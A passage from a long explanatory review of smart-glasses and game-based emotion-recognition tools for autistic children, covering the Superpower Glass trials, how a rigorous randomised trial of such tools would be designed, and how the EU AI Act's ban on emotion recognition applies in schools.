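The study had no control group, so Daniels and colleagues say they can't tell whether the glasses, the passage of time or something else caused the changes. Another problem is that the examiner for the guessing test knew what the study was meant to show, and used the same list of expressions in the same order every time. Children also got extra practice at the test because they took it at check-in appointments during the study.

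Improvement on the SRS-2 was not related to how many days a family had the glasses. Daniels and colleagues suggest the system may work equally well however long a family keeps it. But the number of days wouldn't matter if the glasses had no effect either, and 14 families are too few to tell which explanation is right.

In the pilot, ten of the 14 children noticed mistakes in the emotion labels, and six of the 14 parents said they had made their expressions stronger because of the software's limited accuracy. The children of those six parents were practising partly on exaggerated faces, which they won't see on relatives who don't know about the camera.

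Children with lower IQ scores used Free Play less and Guess the Emotion more, so those who may need the most help with faces got less practice with the recogniser. The five children excluded for low use had an average IQ score of 75, compared with 95 for those who stayed. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about children with intellectual disabilities.

### The trial

Catalin Voss, Wall and their colleagues published the trial in 2019. The 71 children were 6 to 12 years old, and 63 were boys. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards progress. The researchers randomly assigned 40 children to use the glasses alongside ABA and 31 to continue with ABA alone. They asked families in the first group to hold four 20-minute sessions a week, one of them with the child's ABA therapist, for six weeks.

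The trial had four primary measures, meaning the ones that the researchers had picked to decide whether the glasses worked.

| Measure | Based on | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Parents' reports of everyday social skills | 4.58 points in favour of the glasses (p = 0.005) |
| SRS-2 | Parents' answers about autistic traits | Not significant |
| NEPSY-II affect recognition | The child's answers about photographs of children's faces | Not significant |
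| Emotion Guessing Game | The child's answers about an examiner's live expressions | Not significant |

The trial used four measures, which raised the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. If the glasses had no effect and each measure had an independent 5% chance of looking significant, that chance would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The researchers corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of measures, giving 0.0125. The p-value for the Vineland result was well below this threshold. The other three differences also favoured the glasses but did not meet the threshold.

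On the usual Vineland scale, the general population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so a difference of 4.58 points is about 0.3 standard deviations. Working back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about 1.4 to 7.8 points for the true difference. A family would probably not notice a difference at the lower end of that range.

The guessing test gave the most surprising of the non-significant results, because it is almost the same task as the children's favourite activity, with the examiner in the parent's place. If the children had learned anything about naming emotions, it should have shown up there first. Some of them may have scored so well at the start that they had little room to improve. Still, children in the pilot, which had no control group, gained nearly ten points on this test, while the randomised trial found no significant difference between groups.

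### Objections to the trial

The one significant result came from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses. Rebecca Jones, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine, told Furfaro that simply seeing their child in the glasses might have changed how parents judged the child's behaviour. Her research has shown that taking part in a study affects parents' answers even when their children receive no treatment. Bertoldi and colleagues note that the researcher who collected the trial's results did not know which group a child was in. That protects the emotion tests from bias, but not the interviews with parents, who did know. The comparison group had no dummy glasses, which could have made expectations more similar between the groups.

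This objection doesn't prove that the parents were wrong. If hope alone had produced the Vineland result, it should have affected the SRS-2 too, since the same parents filled it in. But parents' hopes may influence some questions more than others, and the two main trials in this field found improvements on different questionnaires. In the EmotiPlay trial, Israeli parents reported an improvement on the SRS-2 and none on the Vineland, the reverse of what happened here.

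By the end of the six weeks, 13 of the 40 children with glasses (33%) and 6 of the 31 without (19%) had left the study. Bertoldi and colleagues attribute most of these losses to difficulties using the device. Another 16 children left before the end of the follow-up period, bringing the total to 35 of 71. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, told Furfaro that children may have found the glasses uncomfortable or an obstacle to natural contact with other people.

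The researchers analysed all the children in their assigned groups, whether or not they finished. This is the right approach, but it requires an assumption about how the missing children would have scored. If the 4.58-point benefit was real for the 27 children who stayed, but the 13 who left gained nothing, the average benefit across all 40 would be about 3.1 points.

Those who stayed averaged 12 of the 24 sessions the researchers had asked for, or about four hours if each lasted the full 20 minutes. Excluding time spent on Guess the Emotion, the recogniser was naming emotions for roughly two and a half hours. It would be surprising if so little practice changed a child's social life, but it also means that the trial didn't test the full programme. More sessions might work better if families were willing to do them.

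According to Furfaro, the Vineland improvement had disappeared six weeks after the treatment ended. This is hard to interpret because there was no untreated group to compare with at follow-up. By then, the children in the comparison group could use the glasses themselves, and the researchers had not tested them again before they got access. Even so, the result does not support the team's plan for children to use the glasses for six weeks, learn to read faces and then stop.

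The trial also involved financial conflicts of interest. Stanford gave Cognoa, a company Wall had founded, an exclusive licence for the technology, as Muoio reported in *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa*. Some of the trial's authors were consultants to Cognoa, shared the patent with Stanford and stood to receive royalties. Google supplied 35 pairs of glasses. The paper disclosed all of this, and neither Cognoa nor the funders helped design the trial. Green nevertheless called the trial "science's use as a marketing exercise". That is too harsh, since three of the four results it reported were disappointing, but people with no stake in the finding do need to test it again.

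### The researchers' case

The researchers argue that the gain on the Vineland is comparable to what standard therapy achieves, and came on top of such therapy. Their strongest practical argument is that glasses that work at home could help children who are waiting for therapy. The American Medical Association, in *Wearable tech supports home therapy for kids with autism*, reports that ABA costs $40,000 to $60,000 a year in the United States and that families can wait up to 18 months for it. However, the trial only included children who already had ABA, so it didn't test the glasses on children who were waiting.

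In an interview, *Augmented Reality Glasses to Improve Socialization Skills in Children with ASD*, Wall also cites the analysis of all assigned children as a reason to believe that the treatment caused the improvement. This analysis makes the result more credible, but it can't remove the effect of parents' expectations.

The paper lists several of the weaknesses. Only 71 of 474 potentially eligible children took part, mostly because the others lived too far from Stanford. The two groups also differed demographically, families used the glasses about half as much as recommended, and there was no direct comparison at follow-up.

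### Why the mechanism is unknown

The trial found some evidence that the glasses helped children get on better with people, but no convincing evidence that they helped children recognise emotions. If the social improvement was real, it may have had a cause other than the obvious one, that the glasses taught children to recognise emotions.

Wall and his co-authors are confident that the glasses work, but write that "to be honest, we don't really know why". One possible reason they suggest is the green border. The team added it only to spare children the frustration of waiting for a label when the software had lost the face, but it also rewards a child every time he looks at someone. A child who looks at people more might seem more sociable to his parents without getting any better at telling fear from surprise. If the border explains the benefit, the glasses would need only a face detector,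 which is simpler and more reliable than an emotion recogniser.

Another possibility is that the glasses simply gave families a reason to play together, as a board game might. Thirteen of the 14 pilot families said that using the glasses had led to more quality time. The emotion labels may also have helped, but by too little to detect in a trial of 71 children, many of whom dropped out.

Wall is less careful elsewhere in the same article, which states that the glasses increase eye contact and improve emotion recognition. The pilot results suggested this, but the randomised trial found no significant improvement in recognition, and none of its four primary measures tested eye contact.

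### The follow-up that stopped early

In September 2019, the Stanford team began a trial, *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* (NCT04049981), to separate two of these explanations. According to the registry entry, it randomly assigned autistic children aged 4 to 8 to one of two versions of the software, one targeting facial engagement (attention to faces) and the other emotion recognition. Families were to use the glasses for about 20 minutes three times a week for four weeks.

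The team stopped the trial because of COVID-19 after enrolling 20 children and does not seem to have published any results. With ten children in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a very large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

Even a completed trial would have left questions open. Both primary measures were again parents' reports, although the team also planned to score the children's behaviour while they interacted with a parent and an experimenter. Every child was to have glasses, so if both groups had improved equally, the researchers could not have told whether both versions worked or whether neither did and the parents reported improvement because they hoped for it.

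### What became of the product

In February 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the glasses "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the agency's review of a promising device but is not permission to sell it. Wall told the AMA that the goal was a widely available treatment covered by medical insurance, but the glasses do not appear to have become one.

There is no sign that the FDA ever authorised the glasses as a treatment. In June 2021, HIT Consultant reported that the agency had authorised a different Cognoa product, Canvas Dx, which is software that helps doctors diagnose autism. Cognoa (2026) was still promoting Canvas Dx in January 2026, when it announced the product's arrival in Saudi Arabia.

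Schools that want to use the system from the 2019 trial can also no longer buy the glasses new from Google, which suspended sales of the last version of Glass on 15 March 2023, according to doc.surf's *google glass*. This alone need not have ended the project, because Wall had said in 2020 that the software would run on other brands of smart glasses.

### Other wearables

Brain Power, a Massachusetts company, built a different system for autistic people, Empowered Brain, on Google Glass. In a safety study that Bertoldi and colleagues describe, 16 of 18 users aged 4 to 21 managed to wear and use it, and those 16 reported no negative effects. Company researchers also published *Feasibility of an Autism-Focused Augmented Reality Smartglasses System for Social Communication* (Liu, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017). Sahin, Keshav and colleagues (2018) reported in *Second Version of Google Glass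 as a Wearable Socio-Affective Aid* that autistic children found the newer glasses easy to use and liked the idea of wearing them at school.

These studies test whether children will tolerate the glasses, which is useful to know before a trial but doesn't show that they learn anything. Tolerating a device in a short study is also much easier than using it at home for weeks, as the dropouts from the Stanford study show.

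More recent wearables mostly monitor the child. Kuca and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which autistic pupils wore an Apple Watch and a sensor that measures sweating, and software recommended changes to the classroom or the activity. Teachers' ratings of behaviour problems improved, but each child had only three half-hour sessions. *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids* (Varghese, July 2026) reports on a device from Qatar University. Such devices might help an adult step in before a child becomes overwhelmed, but they don't teach the child to recognise other people's emotions. There seems to be no newer randomised trial of glasses that do.

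### The trial among other AI studies

The Stanford trial was unusually large. Kuca and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 14 studies, six of which deal with emotions. The median number of participants who received the programme in those six was 12, compared with 40 in the Stanford trial.

The Stanford trial also had a stronger design than most. The review classes only one other study of the six as a randomised trial, and that one tested robot-assisted therapy with seven children in each group. The robot followed fixed rules, so the Stanford trial is the only randomised test of a tool with an emotion recogniser among the emotion studies in the review.

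Some of the review's figures for the trial are wrong. It lists 15 girls in the comparison group, although the whole trial had only eight. It counts eight withdrawals, but 19 children were lost during the treatment phase alone. It also gives the improvement as 4.58 points in the glasses group and 1.05 points in the comparison group, whereas the trial reported 4.58 as the difference between the groups.

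Kuca and colleagues also contrast the glasses with games such as EmoLand, which they present as successful. But the games were tested without a control group, whereas children using the glasses were compared with one and did no better on emotion recognition.

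## What a convincing randomised trial would have to show

The trials of EmotiPlay and Superpower Glass each compared a whole package with usual care, so neither could show what a recogniser contributes. A convincing trial would need another group of children using the same tool with its emotion labels switched off. It would probably need several hundred children. The results would have to be assessed by people who don't know which group each child is in, because parents' ratings can improve even without treatment.

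### Three groups

A school thinking of buying a game needs to know whether the whole game helps. Whether the recogniser adds anything is a separate question, which matters because the recogniser requires filming the child, sometimes gives wrong feedback and makes the game more expensive to build.

One trial can answer both questions if chance assigns each child to the full game, the same game without verdicts, or usual support alone. Suppose independent judges then score the children's expressions out of 20. These invented averages show how differently such a trial could turn out:

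| Full game | Game without verdicts | Usual support | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 10 | The game helps, but the recogniser adds nothing |
| 14 | 10 | 10 | The benefit comes from the recogniser's feedback |
| 12 | 14 | 10 | The game helps, but the recogniser's feedback gets in the way |

A trial whose only comparison was between the full game and usual support would show a benefit in every row, including the one where the recogniser makes the game worse.

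In a trial of smart glasses, the middle group could wear glasses that show the green border around the display when they detect a face but never name an emotion. The Stanford team's unfinished follow-up trial compared two versions of the software in a similar way, but had no group without glasses.

### Sham feedback, no feedback or a human

The comparison game still has to respond when a child makes an angry face. It could give sham feedback, which looks real but doesn't depend on what the recogniser detected. For example, it could replay the feedback another child received, so that both children get the same amount of praise. Families would find it hard to tell which version they had, and their expectations would stay similar. Reed's sham training, in which adults named colours, was much easier to recognise as a sham.

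But sham feedback isn't neutral. The recogniser in the earlier example accepts 80% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones. If a girl makes the right face in 60 of 100 attempts, it praises her 60 times and gives 24 wrong verdicts. A sham that praises 60% of attempts at random would reject 24 of her right attempts and praise 24 of her wrong ones, which makes 48 wrong verdicts. If children given real feedback did better, the recogniser might have helped them, or the sham might have held the others back.

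Sham feedback also raises an ethical problem. A child who believes the game would be misled about her own face half the time. Parents can agree to this for her, but a seven-year-old can hardly give informed agreement to being deceived, and explaining the deception afterwards could make her distrust the next adult who praises her. One could argue that the deception is mild and that unproven recognisers already mislead children without anyone learning from it. That argument is reasonable for adults who know that some participants will get false feedback, but weaker for children who may have come to the game because they already find faces confusing.

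An honest alternative is to give no verdict on the child's expression. The robot could move forward whenever the child has tried, and the game could tell the child that this is how it works. The software could check only that a face is in view, so that children can't win by leaving the room. Researchers could truthfully tell parents that the trial compares two versions of a game and that nobody knows which is better. At the end they should ask parents to guess which version their child had, because if a large share guess correctly, expectations may have differed between the groups.

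Before the main trial, a small study could test whether feedback from a trained person helps children learn. The person would watch the child over a video link and press a button to accept or reject each attempt. If children who get this feedback learn no more than children who get none, a more accurate recogniser is unlikely to help either, and the developers could avoid the expense of a large trial. Parents would judge less consistently, but testing their feedback would show whether families could get the same benefit without the software.

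Researchers now have guidance on explaining whichever version they choose. *SPIRIT-Children and Adolescents (SPIRIT-C) 2026 Extension Statement* (Baba, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 items that the protocol of a children's trial should cover, four of which came from young people. Protocols often leave out how researchers will limit children's anxiety, or whether the tests suit their age. A companion guideline for finished trials adds 13 items. According to BMJ Group's *The BMJ teams up with top paediatric journals to enhance trial conduct* (2026), the questions include how researchers will obtain consent and how taking part will affect a child's daily life.

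### Outcomes from near to far

A child can improve at the game without improving at anything else, so the trial should measure results at increasing distances from the training.

| What researchers measure | Who judges it | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clips and expressions from the game | The game | The child has learned the material |
| New faces and voices, or new recordings of the child's expressions | An answer key, or people who don't know the child's group | The skill extends to new people |
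| Play or conversation on video | Trained coders who don't know the group or the date | The child behaves differently with others |
| Behaviour at school | Teachers who don't know the group | The change has reached the classroom |
| Wellbeing | The child | The child's life is better |

Effects are usually smaller on skills further from those a programme teaches. *Effectiveness of Responsivity Intervention Strategies on Prelinguistic and Language Outcomes for Children* cites an analysis by Yoder and colleagues of how autistic children's social communication responds to treatment. The probability of an effect was 63% for measures of skills the programme had taught directly and 39% for those of skills beyond them.

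The measured effect also depends heavily on who assesses the child. Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 19 randomised trials of social skills groups. The average effect was 0.92 in the young people's own reports, 0.58 on tasks, 0.47 in parents' reports and 0.40 in observers' reports. Teachers' reports showed no significant effect. The large self-reported effect came from young people saying they had learned what skilled social behaviour is (1.15). The effect on whether they said they behaved that way was only 0.28 and not significant. Children could easily learn what fear looks like from an emotion game, too, and not use that knowledge at break time.

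The evidence on technology mostly covers only the rows near the top of the table. *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)* (2023), an updated review led by Sandbank, found some evidence from randomised trials that technology-based programmes improve the specific social and emotional skills they teach.

For an expression game, the best main outcome is probably how often strangers, autistic and non-autistic, correctly name the emotion in new recordings of the child. For a tool that teaches recognition, it would be a test with unfamiliar faces and voices. Both are close enough to the training for a trial to detect a realistic effect, and neither depends on the recogniser. Researchers should then use measures of daily life to judge how useful the tool is. A gain in recognition with no change at school or at home would be a modest achievement, and it would not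 justify using the tool if the children also felt worse.

### Why parents' ratings rise

In *Placebo-like response in absence of treatment in children with Autism* (2017), Rebecca Jones and colleagues ran a mock eight-week autism trial with no treatment. Twenty caregivers answered questions on their phones each week and filled in longer questionnaires in the first and last weeks. Their ratings of the children's problem behaviour fell by 29%, and their ratings on the Social Responsiveness Scale fell by 7%. Clinicians' ratings of the main features of autism did not change significantly.

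The British children in the EmotiPlay pilot started with an average score of about 115 on the second edition of that scale, so a 7% fall would be roughly 8 points. Israeli parents reported a drop of 7.9 points after their children played EmotiPlay.

Parents on the waiting list in the Israeli study filled in the same questionnaires, and their scores did not fall significantly, so the result can't be dismissed as an illusion. In a randomised trial, a change that comes from taking part should appear in every group and cancel out when the groups are compared. The comparison is less reliable when one group has more reason for hope than another, or more contact with researchers. The Transmitter lists several possible causes of such changes, including expectation, growing familiarity with the questionnaires and what parents learn by taking part. According to its report, Jones's study can't identify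 a true placebo effect, because it had no comparison group whose parents answered the questions without visiting the clinic.

*Exit interviews from two randomised placebo-controlled phase 3 studies with caregivers* reports that all but one of the caregivers whose children had received a placebo described at least a minimal improvement. Some of these improvements may have been real, because a hopeful parent may treat a child differently and the child may respond.

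*Effects of Parent-Implemented Interventions on Outcomes of Children with Autism* found that, in programmes parents delivered themselves, parents' ratings gave much the same results on average as observers' ratings. Parents also see far more of a child than any observer does, so their reports are hard to dismiss altogether. But average agreement across many programmes doesn't guarantee that parents will be unbiased about an exciting new device. A trial should therefore collect parents' ratings without letting its conclusion depend on them, and give every group the same visits, phone calls and questionnaires.

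### Observing children on video

The Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC) avoids much of this problem. A child is filmed playing with an adult for 10 to 12 minutes, and a trained coder scores the child's behaviour without knowing the child's group or whether the video comes from before or after treatment. *Insights into the Development of the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change* (Grzadzinski and Lord, 2018) reports high agreement between coders (0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Research assistants typically became reliable after about 12 videos, so a trial would not need expensive specialists to score the videos.

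The BOSCC may not be sensitive enough for an emotion game, though. Grzadzinski and Lord warn that it may miss the effects of programmes that are short, low in intensity or focused on one narrow skill, and most of these games are all three. The early studies found improvements of 0.37 to 0.60 over six to eight months, but they had no control groups. *Utility of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule and the Brief Observation* (Carruthers, Charman and colleagues, 2020) cites three randomised trials, including one of an iPad program for social communication, that found small, non-significant effects on the BOSCC.

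Carruthers and colleagues also applied a version of the BOSCC to recordings from an earlier trial of a therapy delivered through parents. Among 117 young children with few or no words, this version was no more sensitive than the much longer diagnostic assessment it was meant to improve on. Coders also agreed poorly on eye contact, which is a problem for trials of smart glasses because more eye contact is one of the main benefits families reported.

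The choice of play partner also matters, because a better score with a parent who has spent two months practising emotions may reflect a change in the parent. A researcher whom the child has never met is a fairer partner. *Generalisation of Social Communication Skills by Autistic Children During Play-Based Assessments* describes a trial that filmed each child with a parent at home, a teaching assistant at school and a researcher elsewhere, which lets researchers see how far a change carries over to other people and places. These partners are all adults, so a convincing trial would still need some evidence of play with other children, for example in the playground.

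### How many children

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true standardised mean difference between the groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of children needed.

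Some families will leave. If 25% do, researchers have to divide the number by 0.75. If they assign whole schools to a group instead of individual children, they need still more, because children at the same school tend to have similar results. The number then has to be multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of participating children in each school, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With five children per school and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.2.

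| True difference (d) | Children per group | With 25% dropout | With dropout and whole schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 84 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 234 | 281 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 524 | 629 |

The value of ρ is a guess. If it were 0.15, the design effect would be 1.6, and a trial designed to detect a difference of 0.3 would need 375 children per group instead of 281. Assigning whole schools stops children in different groups from sharing the game, but makes it almost impossible to keep teachers unaware of who has it. For a game that children play at home, assigning individuals is better because the trial needs fewer children and teachers can more easily be kept unaware.

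The EmotiPlay trial analysed 74 children. With 37 in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.65 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The recogniser's own effect is probably much smaller, because the ten trials of games that Yuxin Liu's team pooled had an average effect of 0.56 on emotional skills, and the recogniser is only one part of a game. For everyday skills that a programme had not taught, So and colleagues found an average effect of 0.25. It seems reasonable to plan for an effect of 0.3, which would require three groups of 234, or 702 children in total.

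Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for each child's starting score, as Carruthers and colleagues did. If scores before and after training correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, 175 children per group becomes 112, or 150 after allowing for dropout, for a total of 450. Alternative versions of the EmotiPlay tests correlated with each other at 0.56 to 0.70, so 0.6 is plausible for a similar test, though probably not for one taken six months later.

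The group with usual support could also be smaller, because the full game should have a larger effect than the recogniser alone. If the full game's effect is 0.5, a group of 39 is enough to compare with 175 children who have the full game. These numbers don't allow for dropout or the adjustment for starting scores. With so small a group, though, the trial would probably miss a smaller effect of the full game on daily life.

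### Dropout, follow-up and use

An intention-to-treat analysis counts every child in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped playing. Leaving them out can make an ineffective game look beneficial. Suppose a game has no effect on 100 children, of whom 75 would gain 4 points anyway and 25 would gain none. The average gain is 3 points, the same as in an identical comparison group. If the 25 get bored and leave, the remaining players average 4 points, and the game appears to add 1 point.

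Researchers should keep inviting children who stop using the tool to the tests. Some families still won't come, and no statistical method can fully replace the missing scores, so the trial report should show how the result would change if the missing children had gained nothing. A trial that loses nearly half its children by the end of follow-up, as the Superpower Glass trial did, can't give a firm answer under any method.

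The programmes in the 21 trials that Yuxin Liu and colleagues reviewed lasted 8.6 weeks on average. To show that learning lasts, researchers should test the children again at least six months after the programme ends, and withhold the full version from the comparison groups until then. This is a long wait for families who hoped to get the game, but giving one comparison group the game without verdicts would make the wait easier, and families receiving usual support could be promised the better version at the end.

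The software should record how long each child used it and how many times the recogniser labelled an emotion. Total playing time isn't enough, because the most popular activity on the Superpower Glass didn't use the recogniser. These records help explain a disappointing result, but researchers should not use them to exclude children who played too little from the analysis. A larger gain among frequent players would not prove that the game worked either, since those children may have been more motivated or had more help at home.

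### Who takes part

If 15% of the children were girls, as in Yuxin Liu's review, two groups of 175 would include about 52 girls, or 26 in each group. With that many, the trial could detect a difference among girls only if it were about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The researchers would have to recruit girls deliberately and randomise them separately from the boys to keep the numbers balanced.

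The trial would also have to include children who speak little and children with intellectual disabilities, and use tests they can take. Asking children to name emotions aloud would test their speech as well as their understanding of faces. Having them point to a picture would avoid this problem. The BOSCC has a version for people with minimal speech (*Study protocol of a randomized control trial on the effectiveness of improvisational music therapy*) and another for fluent children aged 6 to 10 (*The Brief Observation of Symptoms of Autism (BOSA)*).

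Results from one group may not hold for another. On the diagnostic assessment that Carruthers and colleagues analysed, children who began with few or no words showed a medium benefit from the therapy, while children with some words showed little. An emotion game might well show the opposite pattern. If the budget can't cover enough children from each group, a separate trial for children with intellectual disabilities would be more informative than a large trial that includes only a handful of them.

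### Measuring harm

Autism researchers seldom look for adverse events. An article in The Transmitter reports that only 7% of 150 studies mentioned them, and none described a systematic way of measuring them. The article distinguishes an adverse event, such as a fever during the study, from an adverse effect, such as a broken arm from equipment used in a session. It reserves "harm" for problems that remain long afterwards, such as a fear of a toy from the programme. In Project AIM, Sandbank and colleagues concluded that poor monitoring made it impossible to weigh the benefits of early autism programmes against their possible adverse effects.

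An emotion game is unlikely to injure anyone but could upset a child who keeps losing. Parents could note after each session whether the child was distressed and what had just happened. Comparing these notes with the game's records would show whether distress tends to follow wrong rejections. The researchers should decide in advance how much distress would lead them to stop a child's sessions, or the whole trial.

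Masking is harder to measure, because observers may rate a child who has learned to hide discomfort as more sociable even if the child feels worse. Researchers should ask the children themselves, using pictures if necessary, whether they can show how they feel and whether they feel pressured to smile. They should repeat the questions at the six-month follow-up, when any habit learned from the game would have had time to cause problems.

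Dropout can be another warning sign. In both the EmotiPlay and Superpower Glass trials, more children left the group using the tool than the comparison group. Some families may leave because they are busy, and others because the child dislikes the glasses and refuses to wear them. Researchers should record the reasons for leaving separately for each group, and ask the child as well as the parent.

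### Keeping track of the software

Software, unlike a drug, can change during a trial. If a company updated its recogniser halfway through, children who joined in March and children who joined in September could receive different feedback under the same product name. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trial reports. Under this extension, called CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used and analyse its errors. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which gives 15 items for the plan that researchers write before a trial.

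Both extensions recommend stating entry criteria for the data as well as for the participants. A trial of an expression game should specify whether the software scores faces in profile or in a dark room. Otherwise a recogniser could look accurate because it skipped the difficult moments without reporting them. CONSORT-AI allows researchers to count a failure to produce any output as an error, and they should do so for these games, since the child gets no feedback when the software produces no output.

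Researchers don't always follow this guidance. *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols* examined 12 protocols for trials of AI in cancer care. Eight named the version of the algorithm, seven explained how they would handle poor or missing data, and six stated the criteria for including data.

The guidelines set a minimum for reporting and don't require researchers to measure accuracy for each child, but doing so would be well worth it for an emotion game. Three people who can't see the game's results could label a random sample of 50 attempts per child. If the recogniser's label matched the majority's on 40 of the 50, its accuracy for that child would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. This estimate is rough but good enough to identify children for whom the recogniser hardly works.

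If families agree to the filming, the recogniser could also run silently in the version of the game that gives no verdicts. Researchers could then compare the two groups separately among children whose faces the software reads well and among those whose faces it reads badly. If the full game helped only the children whose faces are read well, better accuracy would be worth pursuing. If it helped both kinds of children equally, the benefit probably has little to do with correct verdicts.

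The simplest plan is not to update the recogniser until the last child has finished the trial. If it adapts to each child, the researchers should keep the method of adaptation the same throughout. If a serious fault forces an update, they should record the date, run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings, and report how many classifications differ. When a recogniser depends on a company's online model, the researchers need a guarantee that the company will keep that exact model available, or the trial may test several products.

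The general guidelines have been updated since 2020. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* puts more emphasis on harms and on describing what the comparison group receives, and asks how patients and the public will help to design the trial. For a game like this, that should include autistic people. The AI extensions appear not to have been updated yet. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a systematic review of medical trials, still refers to the 2020 version of CONSORT-AI. *CONSORT 2025 statement* advises researchers to keep using the existing extensions until they are updated to match it.

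### Registering the trial

Researchers should publish their main outcome, sample size and analysis in a public registry before the first child joins. With five levels of outcome and three groups, a team could otherwise search through dozens of comparisons and report the best one. The plan should also specify how the team will account for testing two main questions. They could halve the threshold for significance, which would require about a fifth more children, or they could test the whole game first and test the recogniser only if the game helps, which would not require a stricter threshold.

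Registration only works if researchers register a trial before it begins and then report the outcomes they registered. In *Evidence-b(i)ased practice*, Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found that only 7% of completed trials of early autism programmes on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov had posted their results there, and 64% had led to a published report. The Transmitter's *Reporting bias widespread in early-childhood autism intervention trials* adds that many researchers register a trial after it has begun, or publish outcomes that differ from the ones they registered.

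Trials in neighbouring fields already include parts of this design. The music therapy protocol uses the BOSCC as its main outcome. *Connecting the Dots* describes a trial of autism screening and early treatment that randomly assigns clusters of participants to groups. Coders score the BOSCC from videos made before treatment, at the end of treatment, and when the children are four and five years old, without knowing the child's group or when the video was made. That trial has no emotion recogniser, but blinded coding and long follow-up would work in much the same way for a game.

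## Legal conditions for use in schools and therapy

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A game that does well in a trial could therefore still be illegal in an EU classroom. The ban doesn't cover families playing at home, and the medical exception can allow therapists to use a certified medical device. The United States and Britain have no equivalent national ban. Which rules apply there depends mostly on what the maker claims the product does and how it handles the recordings.

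### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits anyone from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in education institutions and workplaces. A company that markets an emotion recognition game to schools can break this rule, and so can a school that uses it. The lawmakers' main reasons were that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful and that pupils and employees are in a weak position to refuse.

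Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Data from a child's face, voice or gestures counts even if the software can't identify the child. A clip-based game that only checks which answer a child clicked uses no such data, so schools can use it.

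The ban doesn't mention biometric data. The link comes from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, which apply the Act's definition of emotion recognition to the ban for consistency. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the ban is narrower than the definition because it leaves out intentions, whereas the Commission includes them in the ban.

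The European Commission counts software as recognising an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. A developer might try to use this distinction to stay outside the ban. For example, the ASC-Inclusion tool that compares a child's muscle movements with those in a video could tell the child only to raise the corners of the mouth. If it also labelled the face "happy", it would be inferring an emotion.

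In its examples, the Commission treats software for training actors as emotion recognition, even though actors pose their expressions. This weakens another argument a developer might make, that the software has no emotion to infer when a child poses an angry face on request because the child isn't angry.

### A school that uses an expression game as a lesson

If a teacher makes the ASC-Inclusion race part of a weekly lesson, the ban applies unless the school can rely on an exemption, because the software labels pupils' emotions from their faces and voices. Setting the game as homework wouldn't avoid the ban. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that recognises emotions, which people may use privately but an education institution may not require its students to use.

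The most promising exemption for an expression game is role-play. The Commission would allow emotion recognition for learning in a role-play, for example when training actors or teachers, if the results can't affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. A child practising an angry face is doing something similar, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers a seven-year-old in a compulsory lesson. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for role-play, so a court could reject the exemption altogether. A school that relied on it would have to keep the game's scores out of marks and reports, and probably out of reviews of the child's special educational support.

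The other possibility is the medical exception. The European Commission states that emotion recognition may assist students with autism and that such uses fall within the exception. It adds in a footnote that the systems could help pupils understand the emotions of others. That description fits glasses that name other people's emotions better than it fits a game that assesses the child's own facial expressions.

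The guidelines also limit therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which a maker puts on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements. The autism example doesn't repeat this condition, so it is unclear whether a product without the mark could qualify. But the Commission wants the exception read narrowly, so a school that assumed such a product qualified would be taking a considerable risk.

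Even a certified device must be strictly necessary for an explicit medical need, and the school must limit how long and for whom it is used. One suggested safeguard is a written expert opinion on each case. The school should also consider whether a less intrusive tool would achieve the same purpose. This is hard to rule out, because clip-based games teach children to read emotions without filming them, and no trial has shown that adding an emotion recogniser improves learning.

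### A therapist who uses a certified device

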